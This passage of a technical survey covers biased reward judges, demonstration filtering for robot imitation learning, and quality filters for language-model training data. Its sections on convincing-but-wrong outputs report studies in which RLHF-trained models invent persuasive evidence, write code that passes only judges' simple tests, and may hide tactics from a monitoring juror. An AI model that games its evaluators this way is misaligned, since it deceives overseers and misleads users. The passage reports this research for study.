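*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the bias visible by building the reward from separate scores for named behaviors. The judge, Google's Gemma model, followed a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), but the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers also fitted a version that did not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviors. They found that penalizing sycophancy made outcomes less sensitive to users' stated opinions, though this approach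 protects only against biases that someone has named.

Correcting one bias can also redirect training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a length penalty. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

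In the polish example, suppose the judge also gives 0.2 points per unit of confidence. Removing polish from the reward then leaves confidence as the easiest way to score, provided that a policy can add more than five units of it with the effort needed for one unit of progress.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias was removed or redirected, because the trained policy writes answers that differ from those in the set. They surveyed 30 published remedies, and none was reported with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then checking the outputs for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.

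### Outputs that convince without being right

Optimization can also make the judge less accurate, because the policy learns to produce outputs whose faults are hard to notice. The clearest evidence from human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study of small models by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

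| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

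Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments. For programming, the reward checked only the two simplest tests, because human judges tended to write a few simple tests. The trained model's programs became harder to read and better at passing such tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58%.

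When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. The time limits probably made the effect larger, since three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. *RLHS* (2025) identifies a related weakness, that people usually rate an answer before they know its consequences, and proposes showing them a simulated outcome first.

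Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later replaced the human judges with a model in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained two Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger model as the juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a skeptical juror, training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented evidence increased from about one claim per trial to more than six.

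Telling the prosecutors which tactics were unacceptable, or training them on examples of honest persuasion, helped at first. But when the reward still depended only on the juror's belief, they soon returned to the same tactics. A penalty for each type of unacceptable tactic worked better, reducing the number of types used per trial by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Adding honest examples from a stronger model increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. Prosecutors trained with the penalty were also less persuasive than those trained without it.

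These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the same model played the juror, decided which tactics to penalize and counted them afterwards. A prosecutor could have learned to hide some tactics from it. Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutors to recognize invented evidence. The prosecutors learned to do this almost perfectly but still used nearly as many unacceptable tactics as before.

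## Ranking errors when the best demonstrations are copied

To copy the best demonstrations, the developer scores them all, keeps the top share and trains a policy to imitate those. A ranking error matters only if it moves a demonstration across the cutoff. If an error swaps two demonstrations that both stay above the cutoff, the policy trains on the same data.

Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrations are clean, 40 contain a serious mistake, and the developer keeps 60.

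| Score used for filtering | Clean kept | Defective kept | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Useful | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Random | 36 | 24 | 40% |
| Inverted | 25 | 35 | 58% |

An inverted score tends to rate defective demonstrations higher, so filtering with it is worse than using the full set, which is only 40% defective. The cutoff also matters, because if the developer keeps 80 demonstrations, 20 of them (25%) will be defective even with a perfect ranking.

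### An audit with planted defects

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, June 2026) tested seven automatic scores on demonstrations with known defects. A scripted controller in a simple simulator picked up an object and carried it to a goal. Bedi then damaged 40% of the recordings. In one test the damage was subtle: shaky or trembling movement, a detour, or a recording cut short. In the other, the gripper opened partway and dropped the object. Bedi computed the scores without the defect labels and trained each policy on 150 recordings.

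The table shows five of the scores. Ranking accuracy here means how often a clean recording ranks above a defective one. The robotics papers call this AUROC.

| Score | Accuracy, subtle | Policy success, subtle | Accuracy, dropped | Policy success, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual action statistics | 97% | 71% | 54% | 35% |
| Distance from similar recordings | 87% | not reported | 86% | 48% |
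| Match with the average path | 53% | not reported | 76% | 37% |
| Smoothness | 48% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Variety of actions | 0% | 41% | 47% | 31% |
| No filter | | 55% | | 36% |
| Perfect filter | | 72% | | 63% |

For subtle defects, the best score identified almost every defective recording and recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but it was close to chance at detecting dropped objects. Ranking by smoothness placed a run that dropped the object above a clean one 76% of the time.

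The only score that clearly helped with dropped objects compared both the arm's path and its actions with those of similar recordings. It recovered 12 of the 27 percentage points lost. Comparing each path with the average of all recordings detected the defect fairly well but barely improved the policy. Bedi suggests that comparing a recording with the average of all recordings gives a weaker signal than comparing it with the most similar ones.

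These results come from one task in a simulator without realistic contact physics, with three training runs per condition. Bedi also chose the dropped-object defect partly because it would be hard to detect from actions alone. The success rates are noisy. Smoothness did no better than chance at finding subtle defects, yet the resulting policy scored 70%. The drop from 36% to 27% on dropped objects is within the variation between runs, so the evidence is stronger that smoothness misranked those recordings than that using it harmed the policy.

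### Why some mistakes average out

Bedi's explanation is that shaky movements vary around the right action, while dropping the object adds the same wrong action each time. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, give the formula behind this. If training minimizes the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, then in any state

expected loss = (policy's action − average recorded action)² + variance of the recorded actions.

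As with the clip ratings in R4, training therefore moves the policy towards the average of the demonstrations. Suppose a robot carrying a cup should move 2 cm forward, and three shaky operators move it 1, 2 and 3 cm. The average is 2 cm, so the policy learns the right movement even though two of the three examples are wrong.

Suppose +1 means "keep the gripper closed", −1 means "open it", and every defective run opens it at the same point. With 60 clean and 40 defective runs, the average command is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2, so the gripper stays closed. The useful filter raises the average to 0.67. The inverted filter lowers it to −0.17, and the policy drops the cup. Collecting more demonstrations with the same mix of defects doesn't change these averages. A policy that learns the full range of recorded actions, as many newer ones do, would instead open the gripper about as often as the demonstrators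 did.

Shaky runs can still be worth removing, because averaging out their noise takes data. Suppose 60 steady runs each have a variance of 1 and 40 shaky runs each have a variance of 9. The average of the steady runs has a variance of 1/60, or 0.017, while the average of all 100 has a variance of (60 × 1 + 40 × 9) / 100², or 0.042, so the filter helps. If the shaky runs have a variance of only 2, the average of all 100 has a variance of 0.014, so the filter makes the average noisier. In this example, the shaky runs are worth removing only if their variance is more than about 2.7 times that of the steady ones.

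Filtering out weaker demonstrations can lower the success rate on real recordings. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) reports that, on robomimic's square-nut task, adding recordings by the least skilled operators to an equal number by the most skilled increased the log-odds of success by 0.77 to 1.21, enough to raise a 50% success rate to between 68% and 77%.

### Smoothness as a stand-in for quality

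Smoothness scores have done better on recordings by real people than on Bedi's dropped objects. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, May 2026) proposed splitting the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adding up their power. Novices make many small corrections, which should raise the total, so the developer discards the recordings with the highest totals.

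Discarding half the recordings this way raised average success over eight simulated tests from 58% to 74%. Filtering by known quality labels gave 72%. The largest gain was on recordings that 15 novices made of a robot moving a can, where success rose from 31% to 86%. Sojib and colleagues then asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. Fine-tuning a general-purpose robot policy on each person's full set of recordings gave an average success rate of 15%, compared with 38% when it was fine-tuned on only the best-scoring 60%. Scoring a data set took about ten seconds, while two other methods took five or six hours.

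It is less clear that smoothness produced these gains. By Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies depends on the recorded positions and how many there are, but not on their order. Shuffling the positions would make a path very jerky but would not change its score under the printed formula. Following the same path at half the speed would roughly quadruple the score. The researchers' program may include steps that the formula leaves out, but a score like this could work mainly by discarding long recordings. The researchers compared the score with path length and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but not with duration.

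Duration explains much of the success of another smoothness measure. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested two measures that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed. One, spectral arc length, ranked recordings of the can task by skilled operators above those by unskilled operators 95% of the time, compared with 96% for ranking the recordings from shortest to longest. Among recordings of similar length, the measure's accuracy fell to 63%, although only seven of those recordings were by unskilled operators.

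*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), a follow-up to the audit, reports the same problem in a more realistic simulator. Defective runs lasted 500 steps and clean ones about 325, and five of seven scores separated them perfectly. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the accuracy of those five scores fell to between 44% and 76%. The paper's success rates are harder to interpret. Only 16 of the 80 recordings were clean, and each filter kept 60, so at least 73% of the filtered training data was defective, against 80% of the full set. Yet training on one filtered set gave 90% success, compared with 3% for the full set.

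Bassi also removed duration as a clue by using 3,900 machine-generated attempts that all lasted 150 steps, of which only 18% succeeded. The other measure from Kulkarni and colleagues, trajectory-envelope distance, compares a path with a smoothed copy of itself. It ranked a success above a failure only 38% of the time. In the example Bassi examined, the failed robot mostly hovered while opening and closing its gripper, and a smooth curve fits hovering well. Reaching down and grasping the can took larger movements, which the curve fitted badly.

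Cloning the half of the 3,900 attempts that this measure rated best gave a 24% success rate, compared with 36% for a random half. Training only on the successes gave 89%, but no ranking could have excluded all the failures at this cutoff. Only 716 attempts had succeeded, so even with a perfect ranking, 63% of the best-ranked 1,950 would have been failures.

The test is harsh because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already removed the failed runs. They also call smoothness "necessary but not sufficient" for quality. When a real robot learned to push a block, training on the best 100 of 200 recordings, ranked by trajectory-envelope distance, gave 88% success. Training on all 200 gave 68%, and random sets of 100 averaged 59%, so the gain came from the choice of recordings, not from using fewer of them.

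The type of policy also affects whether a filter helps. In Bassi's tests, keeping the least jerky half of the attempts made no clear difference to a standard behavior-cloning policy. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, succeeded 21% of the time when trained on that half, compared with 12% when trained on a random half.

*Dexora* (2026), a project on two-handed robots, uses smoothness only for a first screening. The developers then replay the recorded actions on the robot and count a recording as high-quality only if the replay completes the task without a collision, a standard that about 15% met.

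### Judging a demonstration by its effect on the policy

A successful recording can still be a bad one to copy. A person may reliably pick up a spoon by its edge, while a robot that imitates the movement keeps dropping it. Demo-SCORE, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, looks for such recordings by testing the policy:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
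2. Run it at several stages of training and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the robot's state.
4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, discard those below a threshold, and train the policy again.

On a simulated task with a square nut, success averaged 94% over six mixtures of demonstrations, up from 80% without filtering. With only ten attempts at each stage, it still reached 92%. On four real tasks, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. In one of them, picking up a strawberry, the method mostly discarded demonstrations that approached from above, which the robot couldn't copy reliably.

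The classifier can mistake something that merely accompanies failure for its cause. CUPID, from Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimates how each demonstration influenced what the policy did. Retraining without each demonstration in turn would answer this directly, but would take one training run per demonstration. CUPID approximates the answer from gradients, which describe how training on an example changes the network. For every action in a test run, it estimates how strongly a demonstration pushed the policy towards that action. The demonstration's score is

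average over test runs of (outcome × total push towards the actions taken),

where the outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose a demonstration's total push was 1 in one successful run and 2 in each of three failures. Its score is (1 − 2 − 2 − 2) / 4 = −1.25, so it is a candidate for removal.

In one test, two thirds of the demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf and the rest lifted it into place. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding failed. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and never succeeded. Demo-SCORE couldn't help because it needs some successes to learn from. Two scores that favored consistent movement rated the lifting demonstrations lower, and policies trained on their selections still slid the bin. CUPID raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. In another test, the policy had learned to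 choose how to pull out a book partly based on the background color, and CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

CUPID needs about as much computation as training the policy, plus 25 test runs on a real robot or 100 in simulation. It doesn't always help. On robomimic's square task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. When Sojib and colleagues compared their own method with CUPID, CUPID's average success was 53%, below the 58% without filtering.

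Both methods still need a judge to decide which test runs succeeded. If the success check for the cup-carrying robot ignores spills, a demonstration that teaches the robot to arrive with a half-empty cup will score well.

### Estimating the effect without test runs

Test runs take time and can damage a robot. *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ; Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a few trusted demonstrations, usually ten. The method trains a policy on all the data and computes the gradient for each recorded step. A step scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of some trusted step, since training on one should then improve the policy on the other. The method averages these scores over each recording and keeps the recordings with the highest averages.

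Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to move a can. About 99% of the steps that QoQ kept came from successes, and the resulting policy succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the best competing method. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 87% and 57%. They set the number of recordings to keep at the true number of successes, which a developer may not know.

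PICKER, from November 2026, avoids even the first training run. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, start with a pretrained policy and a few demonstrations of a new task, and look for useful additions among recordings of other tasks. They compare the policy's predicted action with the recorded one at each step. If the policy moves too far left in both the new task and a candidate recording, training on the candidate should help correct the error. The score for a pair of steps is

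similarity of the two states × agreement between the directions of the two errors.

One new task was to put a book in the back compartment of a desk organizer. A method based on visual similarity chose 23 recordings that were from the same scene but showed the book going into the front compartment. PICKER chose four of those, along with 22 recordings from a different scene that showed the book going into the back compartment.

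On a benchmark of ten tasks, PICKER took 2.1 minutes per task to choose demonstrations, while three methods that train on the candidates, including QoQ, took 13 to 505 minutes. Policies trained on PICKER's choices succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 31% for random choices and 30% to 33% for the three slower methods. QoQ's poor result here is consistent with its success with the can, because separating failures from successes is a different problem from finding helpful recordings of other tasks.

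The slower methods were also unstable. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the selection with a different random seed, only 40% to 55% of the chosen demonstrations overlapped, compared with 90% for PICKER. But PICKER depends heavily on the pretrained policy. Jeong and colleagues expect that if the policy is still very bad at the task, its errors will reveal little about which demonstrations would help.

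## Quality filters for language-model pretraining text

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, amounts to behavior cloning with web pages as the demonstrations. Many pages contain little besides advertising, menus or gibberish, and with billions of pages, there are too many for people to rank. Developers therefore train a small classifier to rank them, and train the language model on the highest-ranked pages.

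### How a filter is built

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. The developer picks documents that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. A classifier learns to tell the good documents from an equal number of random web pages.
4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to come from the good set.
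5. The developer keeps the top-scoring share, often 10%.

A perfect classifier would give page x the score

score = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web measure how common such pages are in the good set and on the web. Suppose how-to guides make up 20% of the good set and 10% of the web, while mathematical proofs make up 1% and 0.1%. Guides score 0.67 and proofs 0.91. The filter prefers proofs, even though guides are 20 times as common in the good set, because only the ratio matters.

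This formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the ratio in place of the difference between two scores. Like a reward function, a filter learns whatever separates the preferred examples from the rest, whether or not the developer cares about it. If the good examples are all formal, the filter gives informal pages lower scores.

Reinforcement learning can produce new behavior that exploits a reward function's mistakes, while a quality filter only chooses among existing pages. The filter's mistakes let in some bad pages and remove some good ones.

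### Who chose the good examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early filter of this kind. Its good examples were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The filter therefore relied on the judgments of Wikipedia's editors, book publishers and Reddit's voters, none of whom had set out to choose training data.

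GPT-3's filter kept each page with probability (2 − score)^−α, rather than using a fixed cutoff. A higher α makes the filter stricter. With an α of 8, a page that scores 0.9 has a 47% chance of being kept, one that scores 0.5 has a 4% chance, and one that scores 0 has a 0.4% chance. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested values of α from 1 to 8 on a similar filter, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text each time. Aggressive filtering lowered the models' performance on downstream tasks.

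To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had a language model, Llama-3-70B, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to score the whole collection. Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 reduced the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

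Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's ratings as the right answers when they tested the small model, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82%. The score therefore measures how well the small model reproduced Llama's ratings, not how well Llama recognized educational pages.

The third filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024). Its good examples were OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The researchers also tried other sets of good examples, each time keeping the top 10% of pages and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The table shows each model's average score on a core set of benchmarks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing gives about 25%.

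| Good examples | Core average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| A mix like GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The choice of good examples changed the core average by up to 6.3 points. Keeping the top 20% of the text instead of the top 10% lowered the average by 2.3 points.

In smaller tests, DCLM's filter raised the core average from 27.5 without a classifier to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. Ranking pages by how likely other pages were to link to them gave 26.1, worse than not ranking them. The researchers also compared filters with human annotators and found that agreement with people didn't predict which filter would produce the best model. The method that asked a language model ranked a page the annotators considered good above one they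 considered bad about 82% of the time, but it produced a lower-scoring model than DCLM's simpler classifier.

### When two filters disagree

Penedo and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu also raised accuracy, from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) then compared FineWeb-Edu directly with DCLM by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each data set, and from mixtures of the two.

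| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests closest to schoolwork, and DCLM did better on the three that rely more on everyday common sense. These results fit what each judge had rated highly, which was textbook-like pages for FineWeb-Edu and conversational explanations for DCLM. Neither data set is better overall. A developer would have chosen FineWeb-Edu after testing only on MMLU, but DCLM after testing only on CommonsenseQA.

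The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters also select mostly different documents. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the documents at least one filter rated as high quality, 10% passed both, 35.4% passed only FineWeb-Edu's, and 54.4% passed only DCLM's.

Changing the model that rates the pages seems to matter less than changing the quality it is asked to rate. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) had Gemma, Mistral and Llama models rate pages for educational value. Gemma gave the highest scores and Llama the lowest, but the three ranked pages in much the same order, with correlations above 0.87. A fixed cutoff of 3 would therefore keep more pages if Gemma rated them, whereas keeping a fixed percentage would keep the same number with any of the models.

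Su and colleagues at Nvidia dealt with the disagreement by combining DCLM's classifier with two of their own. Each classifier sorted all the documents into 20 groups, and a document went into the highest group that any of the three gave it. A document therefore needed a high score from only one classifier, so each classifier's false positives also got through. To check the result, they continued training a partly trained model on each group and used the model's scores on nine tasks to sort the groups into five quality levels.

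Su and colleagues' full data set nearly matched DCLM on MMLU (53.0 against 53.4) and had about four times as much distinct real text. The extra text matters for large models because filters like DCLM's discard about 90% of the data, and repeating the remainder too often brings diminishing returns. Their best subset scored 59.0, although nearly half of it was question-and-answer text that a language model wrote from the web pages.

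### Whose writing GPT-3's filter preferred

The most detailed study of which social groups' writing a filter favors is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica of GPT-3's filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could match to census data.

Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A school's average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher.

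The effects add up, however. In the fitted model, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 is about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Urban location accounts for 6.9 of those points, education for 2.4 and home values for 3. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample covered only newspapers that used one website template.

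Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" was associated with a score 5 points lower, and doubling the length was associated with a score 9 points higher.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with other standards of good writing:

- **Factual reliability.** Scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones showed no significant difference.
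- **Exam grades.** Scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored especially high.
- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than fan fiction.

An article about national politics resembles the news sites that Reddit users link to, whether or not it is true, while a poem doesn't. The filter learned to favor text that resembles those sites because its good examples didn't separate that resemblance from quality. Gururangan and colleagues measured only the filter's scores, so their results don't show how this preference affected GPT-3.

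A filter trained on different good examples can have the opposite bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that DCLM's classifier learned to rate news articles as low quality because its good examples were mostly questions and answers. The evidence is a few misjudged pages, and the paper promotes a competing method.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, May 2026) tested whether style alone could change a filter's decision. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three educational filters, including two of Nvidia's, then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The last column shows the share of pages that failed a cutoff of 3 before rewriting and passed afterwards.

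| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract instead gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which may be a mix-up with the Mixtral filter. The paper's results table contains only the mean scores, so it doesn't show which figure is correct.

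Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 subject areas and tested FineWeb-Edu on 20,000 from each. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area.

Some of the increase may reflect a real improvement, since rewriting can remove clutter and make an explanation clearer for a learner. Su and colleagues had a model rewrite low-quality pages in Wikipedia's style and trained on the results. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies. The test would be stronger if people had compared the two versions.

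The researchers had three students rate each of 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's written criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's, which suggests that the small filter learned to give high scores partly from the Llama model. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the average gap on ordinary pages could be quite different.

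This weakness also makes filters more like reward functions than they first appear. Someone who wants particular pages in a model's training data can rewrite them until they pass, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could do so. The page's author is then optimizing the page for the filter's score.

### Removing bad text or finding good text

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter doesn't quite find more text like the developers' good examples, though developers often think of it that way. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with five sets of good examples. Stricter cutoffs generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. For most sets, however, tightening the cutoff improved the models' predictions of the good examples only up to a point, then made them worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave worse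 predictions than no filter.

This happens because the score is a ratio. It is highest for pages that are common in the good set and rare on the web, so the filter ignores the parts of the good set that look like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one good set into ten groups by filter score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also closer to the science questions, which explains why the models answered those questions better.

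Another method tested, CRISP, picks web pages to match the overall mix of the good set. When the good set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, CRISP's models predicted that set better but answered fewer science questions correctly. CRISP did better on science questions only when the good set consisted of such questions.

DCLM reports similar results. Replacing a third of its filtered pages with sources such as Wikipedia and books lowered the core average from 31.1 to 29.9. The same replacement raised the average for C4, an older and less carefully filtered data set, from 23.7 to 25.9.

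Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered text can even be better than an unlimited supply of the good set. They filtered the web with OpenOrca and treated the top 20% as a new, very large good set. They then trained a second filter on that set and kept the top 1% of the web. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new "good set" was itself loosely filtered web text, so the comparison is close to one between a strict filter and a loose one.

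They also propose a stricter definition of quality, under which clean text should be so much easier to learn from that a model trained on it predicts dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. Text with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test, but text with higher filter scores didn't. They conclude that the filter's "quality" is closer to style or subject, and that the filter is mainly useful for removing bad text.

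A filter can also remove the bad parts of a page and keep the rest. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to classify 328,472 lines and generate labels for the bad ones. The researchers reduced the resulting 547 labels to eight kinds of bad line, such as spam and navigation menus. About 86% of lines counted as clean. Small models trained on the cleaned text did better on HellaSwag, even with up to 25% less data. Two people largely agreed with the labels (an average kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, they saw the model's label before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement.

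A filter that mainly brings training text closer to the benchmarks can also favor copies of them. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, found that DCLM's classifier ranked every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a mathematics test, in its top 5%. If some of those questions had leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages would make them 20 times as common in the training data. DCLM's own cutoff of 10% would make them 10 times as common.

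Leaked test questions don't seem to explain DCLM's gains, however. When DCLM's researchers removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 and its HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4.

### English filters in other languages

Most languages have too few good examples to train their own filter. A common remedy is to represent documents with a multilingual model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings in different languages. A classifier trained on English can then score text in French.

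In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) built a quality filter from DCLM's English examples. It improved models trained on French, German or Chinese by 2% to 4%. But good English pages aren't a full substitute for pages written in the target language. On a test of Chinese knowledge, models trained on educational pages translated from English did worse than those trained on ones written in Chinese.

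The language a filter is trained on can matter little. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one filter on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French web pages. A language model trained on the pages it selected had a higher average score than one trained on pages selected by a French filter. For Chinese, the average score was 42.4% with a filter trained on many languages, 41.9% with a Chinese filter and 40.2% with no filter.

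Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the filters detect meaning or only formatting that the good examples share across languages. Those examples included questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, and MMLU was one of the tests, so some of the gain may come from that resemblance. But scores also improved on less similar tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (October 2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters to over 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They translated about five million pages into English, scored the translations with the English filters, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on the selected pages averaged 53.2% and 53.4%, compared with 53.4% for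 the best existing multilingual filter and 52.9% for no classifier.

They checked for an English bias with CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures. The adapted FineWeb-Edu filter gave 61.6% and the existing multilingual filter 61.4%, but a version trained only on English pages gave 59.3%. The difference is small and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that a filter should be trained on text in the languages it will score. The adapted filters still apply the standards of the English ones, so a page in Basque scores well if the original filter would have scored its English translation highly.

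## Choosing fine-tuning examples for language models

After pretraining, a language model can continue a piece of text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so by supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers, often called instruction tuning. One pair might contain the request "Explain photosynthesis to a child" and a short explanation as the demonstration. These data sets usually contain thousands or millions of pairs, compared with billions of pages for pretraining, so developers can judge each example more carefully.

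### From hand-picked examples to model scores

In 2023, the LIMA project trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples that the researchers picked by hand. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) reports that this model outperformed models trained on far more data. The LIMA team argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. If so, a small set of good examples would be enough.

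Picking examples by hand is slow. AlpaGasus, also from 2023, instead used GPT-3.5 to rate the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca data set on a five-point scale, and kept the 9,000 or so with the highest ratings. GPT-3.5 was rating the work of an earlier OpenAI model, which had written Alpaca's answers.

Deita (2023) used ChatGPT to rate examples for quality and complexity, then trained smaller models to imitate the ratings, much as FineWeb-Edu did for web pages. Deita works down the resulting ranking and skips any example too similar to one already picked. Otherwise, the selection could fill up with near-copies of one good answer.

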